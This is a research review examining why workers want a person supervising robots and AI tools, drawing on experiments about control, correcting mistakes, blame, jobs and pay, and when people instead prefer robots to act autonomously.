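In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration*, Arreghini, Iani and colleagues (2026) compared help on request with unrequested help. They had 18 adults build a tower of coloured bricks from memory three times: alone, with a small wheeled robot that helped only when asked, and with the same robot helping unasked. When helping unasked, the robot fetched the last brick for each layer and announced mistakes. Twelve people preferred unrequested help, five preferred help on request, and one preferred to work alone. Those who preferred help on request said they wanted more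 control. On average, though, participants felt almost equally in control with both kinds of help, at 6.0 out of 7 for unrequested help and 6.2 for help on request.

The robot in this experiment took few decisions away from participants. The researchers had set the tower's pattern, and the robot fetched a brick only after the participant had started a layer, so participants mainly gave up control over when bricks arrived. The robot was also unusually competent because an operator at a nearby desk was steering it, though participants thought the operator was only monitoring it. Participants might have found help on request more attractive if the robot had often brought the wrong brick.

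Arreghini and colleagues modelled their experiment on an earlier one by Baraglia and colleagues, which had a different result. In the earlier experiment, people collaborated best with a robot that helped whenever it could, but most still wanted to control when it helped. Arreghini and colleagues partly attributed the difference to their harder task, which required more memory and more walking. Ratings also differed between people in *When May I Help You?* (2026), in which pairs solved an escape room with a humanoid robot that either waited for them to speak to it or contributed unasked. Introverted people and those with previous experience of robots rated the two versions differently from the others.

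### Deciding without moving

Two studies of office software help to show whether workers object to machines making decisions, though neither study involved robots. Software doesn't physically move, so people who want to stay involved in its work can't be objecting to movement.

Fraile Navarro, Kocaballi and Berkovsky (2025), in *Understanding Clinician Perceptions of GenAI*, asked 38 Australian family doctors to try a mock-up of a medical records system. It could pick out information from specialists' letters, summarise records and turn consultations into notes, each at three levels of automation. For letters, the low setting highlighted possible items and the doctor selected each one. The medium setting listed all the items for the doctor to choose from. The high setting selected everything in advance, and the doctor could remove items. Moving from medium to high changed what happened if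 the doctor did nothing, much like the step from level 5 to level 6 of the ten levels.

For all three tasks, the doctors rated each step up in automation as less safe. More than 70% rated the low setting as safe or safe with caution, while 30% to 35% rated the high setting as probably or definitely unsafe. Even the high setting kept a confirmation step, so some doctors were uneasy about a system that left the final approval to them. The settings also differed in how much the software produced. At the low setting, it transcribed a consultation word for word, and at the high setting it wrote a complete note with advice on decisions. The doctors may have worried about errors in the longer text as much as about losing control.

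Doctors' preferences are harder to pin down because Fraile Navarro and colleagues report two sets of figures that don't match. In their discussion, 42% of doctors chose medium automation for letters, 32% for summaries and 31% for consultations. In their results, the most common answer was "more automated", chosen by 53% for letters, 45% for summaries and 32% for consultations, while 16% to 21% wanted complete automation. In both sets, a middle setting seems to be the most popular, usually without a majority. That roughly agrees with SafetyCulture's poll, in which 58% of British construction workers trusted AI to advise but not to decide.

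Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) covered far more occupations in *Future of Work with AI Agents*. Between January and May 2025, they surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that people do on computers. The workers rated tasks from their own jobs on the Human Agency Scale, which runs from no human involvement to continuous involvement, the opposite direction to the ten levels.

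| Level | Collaboration needed | What this means for the AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | None | It does the whole task alone |
| H2 | Limited | It needs minimal human input to perform at its best |
| H3 | Moderate | It and the human are equal partners and do better together than either would alone |
| H4 | Considerable | It needs human input to complete the task |
| H5 | Essential | It can't function without continuous human involvement |

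H3 was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI experts to rate the same tasks. For 47.5% of tasks, the workers chose more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. They chose the same amount for 26.9% and less for about a quarter. Each task was rated by about eight workers on average and sometimes by only two experts, so the ratings of individual tasks are rough. But random disagreement should push the workers' ratings above the experts' about as often as below, so the imbalance probably reflects a real difference. The experts were judging the AI agents of early 2025. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the gap may now be wider, unless workers have changed their minds too.

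It is less clear whether the workers wanted this involvement. They rated how much collaboration a task would need for the worker and the AI system to complete it effectively. Someone who would gladly hand over the whole task but doubts that the software can manage it would reasonably answer H3. In a separate question, workers rated how much they wanted AI to do a task for them completely. The average rating was favourable for 46.1% of tasks, even after the survey had prompted workers to think about losing their jobs. Many of these workers may not object to a machine making decisions, provided it makes them well.

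The scale also gives each task a single level, so it can't separate deciding from acting. The tasks that workers rated H5 stood out for how much they involved communicating with other people, which gives some indication of what workers would keep. Similarly, none of the 20 workers in the German interviews expected a robot to negotiate or resolve a conflict. On a building site, workers might let a robot find its own way to the hoist but want a person to decide which of two crews uses the hoist first.

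## Why do workers want a person in charge?

At least five explanations are plausible for why workers want a person in charge: they may dislike losing control, want to correct a machine's mistakes, feel torn about capable machines, want somebody to answer for an injury, or fear for their jobs and pay. A poll that records only the preference can't show which of these explain it. Experiments mainly address control, mistakes and mixed feelings, and many of their participants were students or online volunteers. The evidence on blame and pay comes mostly from what workers report.

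### Losing control

People may feel threatened by a machine that can act against their wishes, and a person in charge would reduce that threat. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed people in the United States a video of robots doing various tasks. They told some viewers that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. Those told the robots were autonomous saw robots in general as more of a threat, viewed them more negatively and were more opposed to robotics research.

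The researchers measured "realistic" threats, which are to people's jobs, resources and safety, and identity threats, which are to the feeling that humans are distinctive. Both helped explain the negative attitudes, but realistic threats often had the stronger influence. Viewers therefore seem to have worried more about robots harming people than about robots making humans less distinctive. Because the realistic category combines safety with jobs, it's unclear whether they feared being injured or losing income.

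The main objection to this experiment is that its "autonomous" robot could also ignore orders. A fully autonomous plasterboard robot would choose its own route, but it should still halt when somebody presses the emergency stop. Hearing that a robot can ignore orders is probably much more alarming than hearing that nobody is watching it. The Tampere team mentioned only the absence of human intervention in its descriptions, and found a small effect.

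Liebold, Ohler and Stein (2019), in *Stay back, clever thing!*, looked more directly at the feeling of control. In a laboratory, 125 people met a virtual reality character that they believed was a fully autonomous system for assessing personality. People's sense of control in the situation and their beliefs about human uniqueness both predicted how threatened they felt. Those who felt more threatened were also more averse to the system. These are correlations, so they can't show that giving people more control would make them feel safer. A nervous person might report little control, a strong threat and a dislike of the system without any of these causing the others.

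Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies of how robots affect people's autonomy and sense of agency, only two of them in industry. Some of the experimenters measured sense of agency indirectly. A participant acts, for example by pressing a key, and then estimates the delay before a tone. People tend to perceive the delay as shorter when they feel they caused the tone, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency.

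Two of the experiments found that people had a weaker sense of agency when doing a task with a robot than when doing it alone. But Glawe and colleagues found no clear trend across all 22 studies. One large analysis, for instance, found that industrial robots reduced workers' autonomy in repetitive jobs but increased it in jobs that also involved social tasks or computer work.

A human supervisor may not restore workers' sense of control. In one experiment in the review, people's sense of agency was about the same whether a human or a robot gave them instructions, and it was highest when nobody did. If that holds at work, taking orders reduces people's feeling of control even when the orders come from a human. Similarly, in the household study by Yang and colleagues, people felt no more in control with a robot steered by a stranger than with an autonomous one. The review can't settle this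 because it excluded robots that need an operator's control, so it couldn't compare them with autonomous ones.

Loss of control also poorly explains what bystanders want, because they have almost no control to begin with. At most, the electrician on the stepladder could shout to a colleague steering the plasterboard robot. Bystanders may gain a feeling of control in other ways. Glawe and colleagues describe an experiment with delivery robots in which people had a stronger sense of agency when they could see the robot's predicted path. Their sense of agency fell when the display instead showed the path predicted for them, because they felt under pressure to follow it.

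Construction professionals describe control in more practical terms. Emaminejad and Akhavian (2023), in *Trust in Construction AI-Powered Collaborative Robots*, interviewed 11 of them in the United States in 2022, after showing them a video of robots on building sites. Several wanted a manual override, and Emaminejad and Akhavian conclude that control over the robot is essential to workers' trust. But the 11 were mostly executives and technical managers. The closest to the crews were three superintendents, who run work on site, so this is largely evidence of what managers think workers want. An override also both gives people control for its own sake and lets them step in when the robot gets something wrong.

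### Correcting mistakes

Anyone who expects a robot to make mistakes has a practical reason to want a human nearby to correct them. The best-known test of this idea, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), used a statistical model rather than a robot. Participants forecast the percentile ranks of 20 high school students on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could use the model's forecasts instead of their own, and they knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Better forecasts earned them more money. The experimenters varied how much participants could change the model's forecasts if they chose to use it.

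| Experiment | What people could change | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| First, 288 people | Nothing | 32% |
| | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| | Any 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% |
| Second, 816 people | Nothing | 47% |
| | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| | Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| | Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

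Even a very small allowance had nearly the full effect. Letting people change each forecast by up to 2 percentiles raised the share who chose the model by 21 percentage points, although changes that small could cut the model's average error by at most about 11% (2 / 17.5). Among people who chose the model, those who could change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles changed it by only 5.0 on average, and those who could change it by up to 2 changed it by 1.3.

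This pattern is hard to explain if people mainly wanted to remove errors, because they would then have cared how much they could change. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily a lot. Their result therefore supports a wish for control at least as well as it supports a wish to correct mistakes. The wish for control may not be specific to machines, because in a supplementary experiment people also preferred another person's forecasts when they could modify them.

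Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with 280 people and a different task, predicting how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour. When participants couldn't change the model's predictions, 51.1% chose to use it. When they could change each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% did. Some participants also saw charts of how the model used the weather and the time of day. Of these, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The charts appeared only once, before people chose, so a better explanation might have done more. Still, a crew may care more about being able to change a robot's route than about knowing why the robot chose it.

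Participants had some reason to want to make changes. In the bicycle experiment, 68 people beat the model, and 67 of them had seen its predictions. But most people did worse than the model, and being allowed to make changes helped them mainly because it made them willing to use the model at all.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a human's, and they point to the millions who rely on Google Search and Netflix. An earlier experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey suggests why people trust algorithms in some situations and distrust them in others. Most participants chose the algorithm when they knew nothing about its performance, but many turned against it after seeing it make mistakes, even when they had also seen it do better than a human. Workers on a site might therefore feel some goodwill toward a new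 robot until they first see it make a mistake.

*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) offers a rival explanation, using a mathematical model of a worker and an employer who can't directly observe the worker's skill. A worker who always repeats the algorithm's forecast appears to add nothing, so even a low-skilled worker sometimes overrides the algorithm to look skilled, which makes the forecasts less accurate. Workers do this more often when the algorithm is less certain. By the same reasoning, a supervisor who never stopped the plasterboard robot might start to look unnecessary. Reputation can't easily explain the forecasting experiments, though, because participants had no employer to impress and earned their bonuses for accuracy alone.

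Forecasting is also a poor substitute for supervising a loaded robot in a corridor. Forecasters can take their time, a mistake costs them a few dollars at most, and nobody gets hurt. Someone supervising a moving robot may have only a second or two to act, and the most useful correction is usually to stop the robot rather than adjust its path slightly. The participants could also choose whether to use the model, a choice few workers have with a robot.

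The results probably apply best to decisions made before the robot moves. If the crew lining the walls could make a small change, like the 2 percentiles in the experiments, they might be more willing to accept the robot's other choices. For example, they could shift its drop-off point by a metre or delay a delivery by five minutes. The experiments don't show how the electrician would react, because the electrician can't change the plan.

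### Mixed feelings

A robot that can do more alone is more useful, but it also gives workers more to worry about. A worker who is both hopeful and worried might settle on supervision as a compromise that keeps the robot's help and limits the risk.

*Robocalypse?* (Stapels and Eyssel, 2021) tested the first part of this idea on 163 German university students. Each student read about VIVA, a planned social robot for the home, and saw a picture of it. In one description, VIVA moved around and recognised people only on command. In the other, it did so independently and also suggested activities. The students then rated on a seven-point scale how conflicted, undecided and mixed their feelings were. The average was 4.27 for the more autonomous robot and 3.96 for the less autonomous one. Given the standard deviations, this difference is a Cohen's d of about 0.27, close to the 0.24 in the Tampere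 comparison.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Stapels and Eyssel report a significant difference, but their test seems to combine the effects of the robot's autonomy and the student's technology commitment, meaning willingness and ability to use new technology. When they separated the two, the effect of autonomy was no longer significant. A simple comparison of the averages gives a similar result. If the two groups were about equally large, a gap of at least 0.31 points would appear by chance about 9% of the time.

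The students also listed their positive and negative thoughts about having VIVA at home, which gave a second measure of mixed feelings. Stapels and Eyssel halved the total number of thoughts, then subtracted the difference between the numbers of positive and negative ones. Three positive and three negative thoughts give a score of 3, and five positive and one negative give −1. The scores were almost identical, at 2.02 for the more autonomous robot and 2.12 for the other. Students liked the more autonomous robot better, rating it 5.18 out of 7 compared with 4.76 for the other, and trusted it no less.

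One reason for the weak result may be that the two versions of VIVA were too similar. Students rated the more autonomous version's autonomy at 4.55 out of 7 and the other's at 4.18. In the example they read, even the more autonomous VIVA asked permission before it played music, which is about level 5 of the ten levels. The experiment therefore did not test how people respond to a fully autonomous robot, as this report defines it, or whether they would want a supervisor for one.

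Mixed feelings can make questionnaires harder to interpret. A worker who marks the middle of a scale between "anxious" and "relaxed" may have no strong feelings, or may feel strongly both ways. Stapels and Eyssel found that the difference affects decisions. For each extra point of felt conflict, the odds that a student would refuse to live with VIVA were 1.45 times as high. The positive thoughts behind this conflict included 241 about help with everyday life. The negative ones included 143 about privacy, 81 about becoming dependent on the robot or otherwise losing autonomy, and 77 about technical trouble.

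### Somebody to answer for an injury

Putting a person in charge of a robot makes it clearer in advance who is answerable for an accident, and it gives that person a reason to be careful. If a robot runs over someone's foot while an operator is steering it, an investigator knows whom to question first, whereas if the robot is autonomous, the fault could lie with the manufacturer, the site manager or whoever left a pallet in the corridor.

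In the closest experiment, a simulated bricklaying task, workers' trust in a robot depended on whether they blamed themselves or the robot for a failure. *Attributing responsibility for performance failure on worker-robot trust in construction collaborative tasks* also reports that watching one robot fail changed people's trust in the others, which the researchers call trust transfer. If a contractor never establishes why one robot dropped a load, crews might therefore become wary of the others on site too.

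However, a failed bricklaying task is much less serious than an injury, and trusting a robot is not the same as wanting a supervisor for it. Some of the link between blame and trust may also arise because people more readily blame a robot they already distrusted. A better test would compare two identical robots with identical controls, with a named person answerable for only one of them.

Blame also affects people differently depending on their role. A bystander benefits when somebody else is answerable for the robot, but the supervisor may not, especially if the robot moves too fast for anyone to stop it in time. A worker might therefore want every robot on the site to have a supervisor and still refuse to supervise one.

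In Volvo CE's survey, only 17% of construction workers worried about not knowing whom to blame. Workers seem more concerned about the common problem of having to fix a robot's bad work. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Workers' Acceptance of Robotics in Construction*, interviewed 40 workers on a large housing project in southern China that was testing several robots, including a concrete wall grinder and a floor smoother. For 21 of them, the quality of a robot's work was an important factor in whether they accepted it, because they had to repair its defects. Most preferred to finish a job in one go and were reluctant to redo work for a robot. A supervisor would help these workers only by preventing the defects or making sure somebody else paid for the repairs.

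### Jobs and pay

A supervised robot keeps at least one person employed, and people may also see it as a tool that helps workers rather than replaces them. Workers might therefore prefer supervised robots for economic reasons, even if they feel safe around autonomous ones. Unions bargain over automation partly for such reasons.

No experiment described here tests this explanation, but the most common fears in an online survey of 391 employees who had used physical robots at work were about jobs. About two-thirds of them lived in the UK, and most of the rest lived in the United States. They described in their own words what they feared about working with robots in the future. Lost jobs, changed roles or mass unemployment came up 165 times, unreliable robots 94 times, safety (including hacking and privacy) 61 times, and poor or unethical decisions 45 times. Robots taking over came up 31 times,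 though some of those respondents meant taking over the labour market.

These answers came from people with experience of robots, and they give a different impression from the experiments on threat and control. Few respondents described anything like a loss of personal control. Unreliability was a more common worry, which supports the idea that people want someone who can correct mistakes. One respondent feared mistakes that nobody would notice for a long time. But the survey question was specifically about fears, so the answers don't measure how much these people worried compared with how much they welcomed robots. Even so, 65 respondents said they had no fears. Only 12 of the 391 respondents worked in construction and 13 in transport or warehousing, and more than half had used robots only in a previous job.

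Of the 40 building workers interviewed in southern China, 23 saw robots as competitors and 19 said that the company must guarantee their income however well the robot performed. Some would accept a robot that slowed them down if they received a reasonable income, for example through hourly pay. Others didn't want the company to cut their pay if a robot saved them time. Workers aged 30 to 49 were less favourable to robots than those in their twenties or fifties, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to greater financial pressure.

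Twenty-five of the 40 workers named limited coverage as a weakness, since the robots couldn't reach corners or narrow spaces. Yet this hardly affected whether they accepted the robots, because a robot that could cover everything would have threatened their jobs.

Fear of losing jobs explains why workers might dislike robots in general much better than it explains why they would prefer supervised ones, because supervised robots replace people too. If a plasterboard robot does the work of three labourers, a supervisor saves one job at most, and less than one if the same person watches several robots. That job may go to a technician rather than to one of the labourers. Some of the 391 employees even counted supervision among the drawbacks of robots. They feared extra work, and one described it as "babysitting the robot".

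Of the 40 workers in southern China, 35 said that whether they accepted a robot depended on how well it helped them with their work, more than mentioned any other factor, including pay. Seventeen were positive about robots, 12 were neutral and 11 were negative. Zhang and colleagues also interviewed 13 site managers, who said that companies typically made workers use robots without asking for their views. Most workers would go along with using a robot if the company required it, provided that their income was secure. All 40 worked on a single project during a downturn in Chinese construction, which probably made them more anxious about work.

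### Remedies for different causes

Each explanation suggests a different way to make workers more comfortable with a robot.

| Explanation | Main evidence | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Losing control | Experiments and correlations, mostly outside workplaces | A stop button within reach, and some say in what the robot does |
| Correcting mistakes | Strong experiments on forecasts, and workers' reports of unreliable robots | A chance to change the robot's plan before it moves |
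| Mixed feelings | One experiment with a weak result | Specific answers to specific worries, such as what the cameras record |
| Blame | A simulated task and workers' reports | A named person who is answerable, and a rule on who pays for repairs |
| Jobs and pay | Interviews and questionnaires | A guarantee of income or hours |

A remedy for one cause may do nothing for another. If the contractor adds a stop button to the plasterboard robot, the electrician gains some control over it. A labourer who used to carry the boards gains nothing, because the robot takes away the same hours of work with or without a button. Guaranteed hours would help the labourer but leave the electrician just as nervous on the stepladder. The button could also increase worries about blame, since an injured worker's colleagues might ask why the person nearest didn't press it.

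A human supervisor partly addresses all five concerns, which may be why so many workers, with very different worries, say they want a person in charge. But a supervisor may not address any one concern well. A supervisor based in the site office can answer for an accident but gives the electrician little sense of control, and one who has no authority over pay can't reassure the labourer.

A contractor could find out which concern matters most by giving one crew a stop button, another guaranteed hours, and a third the right to change delivery times and drop-off points. If the crew with guaranteed hours no longer minded whether anyone was watching the robot, they had probably been worried about their pay.

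## When does the preference weaken or reverse?

People are more willing to let a robot take control when this saves them tedious work and a mistake would have minor consequences. In several experiments, participants preferred the robot to take the lead, so the preference for human control can reverse. But most of these experiments were small and took place in laboratories with light objects such as toy bricks and pens, so it's unclear how often this would happen on a building site.

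### Letting a robot plan the work

One of the clearest reversals comes from *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015). The researchers recruited 24 people aged 20 to 42 around a university campus. Each participant joined a team with a PR2, a large wheeled robot with two arms, and a human assistant played by an experimenter. The team had to fetch eight kits of parts and assemble them into a Lego model. The robot could only fetch, while the humans could fetch and build.

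Every participant tried three arrangements: assigning all the jobs, choosing only their own jobs and leaving the rest to the robot, and letting the robot assign everything. Participants were most willing to work with the robot again when it assigned everything, and least willing when they had to assign all the jobs themselves. The researchers had expected the second arrangement to be the most popular.

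| Who assigned the jobs? | Average planning time | Average assembly time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 315 s | 582 s | 897 s |
| Both | 108 s | 564 s | 672 s |
| The robot | 30 s | 520 s | 550 s |

Leaving the planning to the robot cut the total time by 39%, from 897 to 550 seconds, and 285 of the 347 seconds saved were planning time. One participant said planning for three was "a headache". Another disagreed: "There is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers." A few suggested that the robot should assign the tasks but let people override it, which is close to supervising it.

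In the study by Schmidbauer and colleagues, Austrian factory employees mostly preferred to divide the work themselves, but they had only 13 steps to split with one robot. Gombolay's participants had to assign 16 jobs to three workers on blank paper, while allowing for deadlines and shared workstations. People may enjoy choosing their own tasks but dislike scheduling work for a team.

Saving time doesn't fully explain the result, however. In a second experiment, another 24 people did the same job with a human in place of the robot. This colleague only pretended to plan, while the same software secretly produced the schedule. Handing over the planning again saved participants about three minutes, but it made little difference to how they rated the colleague. Gombolay and colleagues had predicted that the ability to plan would improve people's opinion of a robot more than of a human, because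 people expect less of robots. Part of the preference may therefore have been pleasant surprise, which could fade as people get used to the robot.

The experiment is good evidence that people will sometimes let a machine decide who does what. But the robot drove itself under all three arrangements, so the experiment didn't test whether people want someone to watch the robot while it moves.

### Sorting blocks and balancing them

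The same people can want different amounts of control over different tasks. In *Preferred Interaction Styles for Human-Robot Collaboration Vary Over Tasks*, Schulz, Kratzer and Toussaint (2018) asked 12 people to arrange six blocks on a table with a PR2 robot. In one style, the robot and the person each decided what to do next. In another, the person told the robot which block to place. In a third, the robot also told the person what to do.

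| Task | People who preferred the robot to act on its own | Was this significantly faster than giving it commands? |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the blocks by colour | 8 of 12 | Yes |
| Stack them in a set order | 5 of 12 | No |
| Build a bridge | 6 of 12 | Yes |
| Balance an upside-down bridge | 3 of 12 | No |

In the balancing task, the person and the robot had to place blocks on opposite sides at the same moment, or the structure would fall. Seven people preferred to give commands for this task, saying they wanted control. Autonomy was more popular for the two tasks in which it clearly saved time.

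These numbers are small. At least five people must have turned against the autonomous style between sorting and balancing. If exactly five changed their minds, all of them would move in the same direction by chance about one time in 16. The tasks also always went from easiest to hardest, so people may have wanted more control because the work was difficult rather than because they had to coordinate with the robot.

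In an earlier experiment by Schulz and colleagues, ten people built a bridge with the robot. The task took 64 seconds on average when the robot acted on its own and 84 seconds when people gave it commands. It took 118 seconds when the robot waited to help until the person seemed to be having difficulty, and people rated this approach as less efficient and less natural than either of the others. Having a robot wait until people need help therefore isn't necessarily a good compromise between autonomy and control.

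Their last experiment, with ten more people, found a better compromise. The robot acted on its own but told the person what to do next, and it waited for the person's word before letting go of a balanced block. Six of the ten preferred it to the purely autonomous version, even though it was slower on every task. People could apparently accept autonomy for most of a job if they controlled the moment when timing mattered.

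### Liking a robot and feeling secure with it

People can like an autonomous robot best and still feel less secure with it. In *Evaluation of Impression Difference of a Domestic Mobile Manipulator*, 36 people, 33 of them engineering students, used a text chat to ask Toyota's Human Support Robot to fetch a pen. They dealt with a remote operator, the robot itself, or both. In the combined version, the robot drove itself but openly asked the operator for help picking up the pen.

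| Version | Friendliness (out of 5) | Average rank for affinity | Average rank for sense of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled | 3.17 | 2.44 | 1.75 |
| Autonomous, with an operator helping | 3.83 | 2.08 | 1.83 |
| Autonomous | 3.97 | 1.47 | 2.47 |

The autonomous robot ranked best for affinity and worst for security. The combined version ranked almost as high as the autonomous one for affinity and about as high as the remote-controlled one for security. This favours supervised robots, since people seem to have gained most of the benefits of both autonomy and remote control.

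The robot behaved almost identically in every version. It always drove itself, and an operator always marked the right pen on a camera image, though participants in the autonomous version didn't know this. Participants were therefore responding to what they believed about the robot and to whom they were chatting with. In the remote-controlled version they talked only to the operator, which is probably why they felt less affinity for the robot.

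The security result also depends on when the researchers asked. Right after each trial, people rated themselves slightly more relaxed with the autonomous robot (4.06 out of 5) than with the remote-controlled one (3.72). They ranked the three versions for security only at the end, when they could compare them. The researchers suggest that some people had by then reconsidered how much the operator contributed. A worker might feel calm beside an autonomous robot but still prefer, on reflection, that someone watch it.

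The paper appeared online in December 2025, but it describes an October 2020 robot competition as a future event, so the experiment predates the competition. Robots have since become much better at conversation. *Human perception in social tasks* (Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell Zulueta, 2026) compared a teleoperated robot with an autonomous one that ran on a large language model. People saw the autonomous robot more favourably in tasks that needed quick access to wide-ranging information, but human operators did better in tasks that required awareness of the surroundings and reasoning about context.

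The autonomous robot in that comparison had no visual input, which put it at a disadvantage in tasks that depended on its surroundings. A robot with cameras might have done much better. The result still suggests that people's preference about who has control depends partly on who is more competent at the task, and could shift as robots improve.

### One robot, two descriptions

In *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues (2025) tested whether people trust the same robot less simply because they believe nobody is controlling it. The study involved 33 people in a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. Each person met Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot that an operator always controlled from another room. The researchers told 16 people that the robot was autonomous and 17 that a human was controlling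 it. They also showed the second group the control room and had the operator check the robot before each task.

Pepper asked the participants to show an identity document, put out food and water for a cat, play a number puzzle, and dance. Both groups mostly cooperated, except with the dancing. Thirteen of the 16 people in the autonomous group showed their identity document, compared with 12 of the 17 in the other group. Afterwards, everyone rated the robot on an eight-point trust scale.

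| Rating | Told it was autonomous | Told a human controlled it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 6.36 | 5.16 | 0.04 |
| Capable | 5.85 | 5.10 | 0.14 |
| Reliable | 5.62 | 5.13 | 0.35 |
| Ethical | 6.01 | 5.88 | 0.94 |

Only the sincerity ratings differed significantly, and they were higher for the supposedly autonomous robot. People may find it odd to call a robot sincere if they think somebody else is choosing its words. The difference may also be due to chance. Fallahi and colleagues compared the groups on four trust ratings, three ratings of the robot's social qualities and five behaviours. If the description had no effect on any of these measures and the 12 tests were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95¹²).

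A sample this small can rule out only large effects. With groups of 16 and 17, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation. They would detect a difference of 0.24 standard deviations, the size found in the Tampere team's online comparison, only about one time in ten. The behavioural results are similarly imprecise. The data on showing an identity document are compatible with anything from about 18 percentage points less cooperation with the supposedly autonomous robot to about 40 points more.

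The experiment is therefore good evidence against a strong general distrust of autonomous robots, at least for friendly household tasks, but it doesn't rule out that the robot's description makes some difference. People in the remote-controlled group were also more conscientious on average, which might have affected how they rated the robot or followed its requests.

### Pooled results and mental load

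Combining many experiments can compensate for small samples. In *Let's Work Together*, Ötting, Masjutin and colleagues (2020) pooled 380 effect sizes from 81 experiments on how a robot's design, including its autonomy, affects performance, acceptance, trust and mental workload. But an average over so many tasks can hide how the effect of autonomy depends on the task. If autonomy makes sorting blocks more pleasant and balancing them less pleasant, the two effects partly cancel out. In *My workmate the robot*, a conference paper on an earlier version, Ötting, Masjutin and Maier (2019) also warned that their results could be biased because researchers often report statistics only for significant findings.

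Fallahi and colleagues summarise two other meta-analyses that illustrate how averages can mislead. In one, people tended to trust robots more when the robots were more autonomous, although unexpected behaviour could severely reduce that trust. In the other, trust fell when robots carried out essential tasks without human supervision. Both findings could be right if people trust autonomous robots except when the task is important or the robot behaves unexpectedly.

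Gombolay's participants felt relief at giving up planning because it left them with less to think about. Some construction researchers have found more mental load with more autonomous robots, but this is a different kind of load. Someone working next to a robot that chooses its own movements has to keep checking what it is doing.

The construction evidence is also weak. *Exploring psychophysiological methods for human-robot collaboration in construction* (Wong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 papers that used brain activity, heart rate or other body signals. Most were at the proof-of-concept stage, and participants were often students with no site experience. *Human-Robot Collaboration Levels in Construction* (2024) reports a bricklaying experiment in which people worked near a small robot, cooperated with it or collaborated closely. Only physical demand differed significantly between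 these conditions; mental demand did not. The experiment varied how closely people worked with the robot rather than its autonomy, so it doesn't contradict the other construction findings. But it suggests that a robot's presence doesn't always add mental load.

*The effect of human autonomy and robot work pace on perceived workload* (van Dijk, Baltrusch and colleagues, 2023) separates the two kinds of load better. In this factory-style experiment, 20 people in the Netherlands placed coloured tiles on boards opposite a two-armed robot. Either the person chose the order and the robot matched each tile, or they swapped roles. Each board took 90 seconds either way, so letting the robot lead couldn't finish the job sooner.

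When people led, which only meant that they could start and choose the order, they reported less workload on all five measures: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. They also placed each tile faster, in 6.8 seconds on average compared with 7.5.

The difference wasn't purely due to control, because the boards also differed. Marks on the board showed people which colour to place when they led, but when the robot led they had to watch which tile it picked. Part of the extra workload may therefore have come from monitoring the robot. Monitoring would also add to the workload in many real jobs, since workers must find out what a robot has decided before they can follow it.

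### Why the results conflict

Three explanations could reconcile these results. People may dislike autonomous robots mainly when they have to imagine them, or mainly when a mistake could do serious harm. Alternatively, they may accept less control only if it saves them enough effort.

| Study | Did people work with a real robot? | Could a mistake do serious harm? | Did robot control save time or effort? | What did people favour? |
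|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampere team | No | Not stated | Not stated | Some human control, slightly |
| Yang and colleagues, medicine and allergies | No | Yes | Yes, in principle | Steering the robot themselves |
| Yang and colleagues, plants and mail | No | No | Yes, in principle | Robots that act by themselves |
| Gombolay and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | The robot assigning the work |
| Schulz and colleagues, sorting | Yes | No | Yes | The robot acting on its own |
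| Schulz and colleagues, balancing | Yes | No | Not clearly | Giving commands |
| van Dijk and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Leading, which felt like less work |

#### Imagined and real robots

Experience with robots doesn't by itself explain when people want control over them. People who worked with real robots sometimes wanted control and sometimes gave it up, as did people who only imagined working with them. In Shayesteh and Jebelli's study, people who laid virtual bricks with a robot still trusted it more with a human in the loop.

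Experience seems to make people more positive about robots in general, but by less than a comparison of workers with and without experience suggests. Finnish researchers surveyed the same 830 workers four times between autumn 2019 and spring 2021. They asked how comfortable people would be with a robot as equipment and as a colleague, and added the two answers for a score from 2 to 14. Workers who had used or interacted with a robot scored 1.33 points higher than those who hadn't, after controlling for factors such as income and personality. But when a worker gained experience during the study, their score rose by only 0.32 points.

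The smaller figure is a better estimate of the effect of experience because it compares people with themselves. About three-quarters of the larger gap may reflect which people encounter robots. The gain was statistically clear for robots as equipment but not for robots as colleagues. These workers may have had only brief contact with a robot, so months of daily work could have a larger effect.

How much people like robots can change without changing how much supervision they want. In *Robotic support for older adults with cognitive and mobility impairments*, each participant's willingness to trust Stretch, the one-armed robot from the household study by Yang and colleagues, either stayed the same or rose by about 20% after they used it. But the participants directed the robot themselves, so they may just have become more confident in their own control. They also had more reason than most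 workers to welcome its help.

A crew that watches a robot deliver plasterboard without trouble for three months might stop caring whether anyone supervises it. If the robot drops a load in the first week, though, they might want more supervision than before. Dietvorst and colleagues found a similar reaction to forecasting algorithms, which people lost confidence in after seeing them make mistakes.

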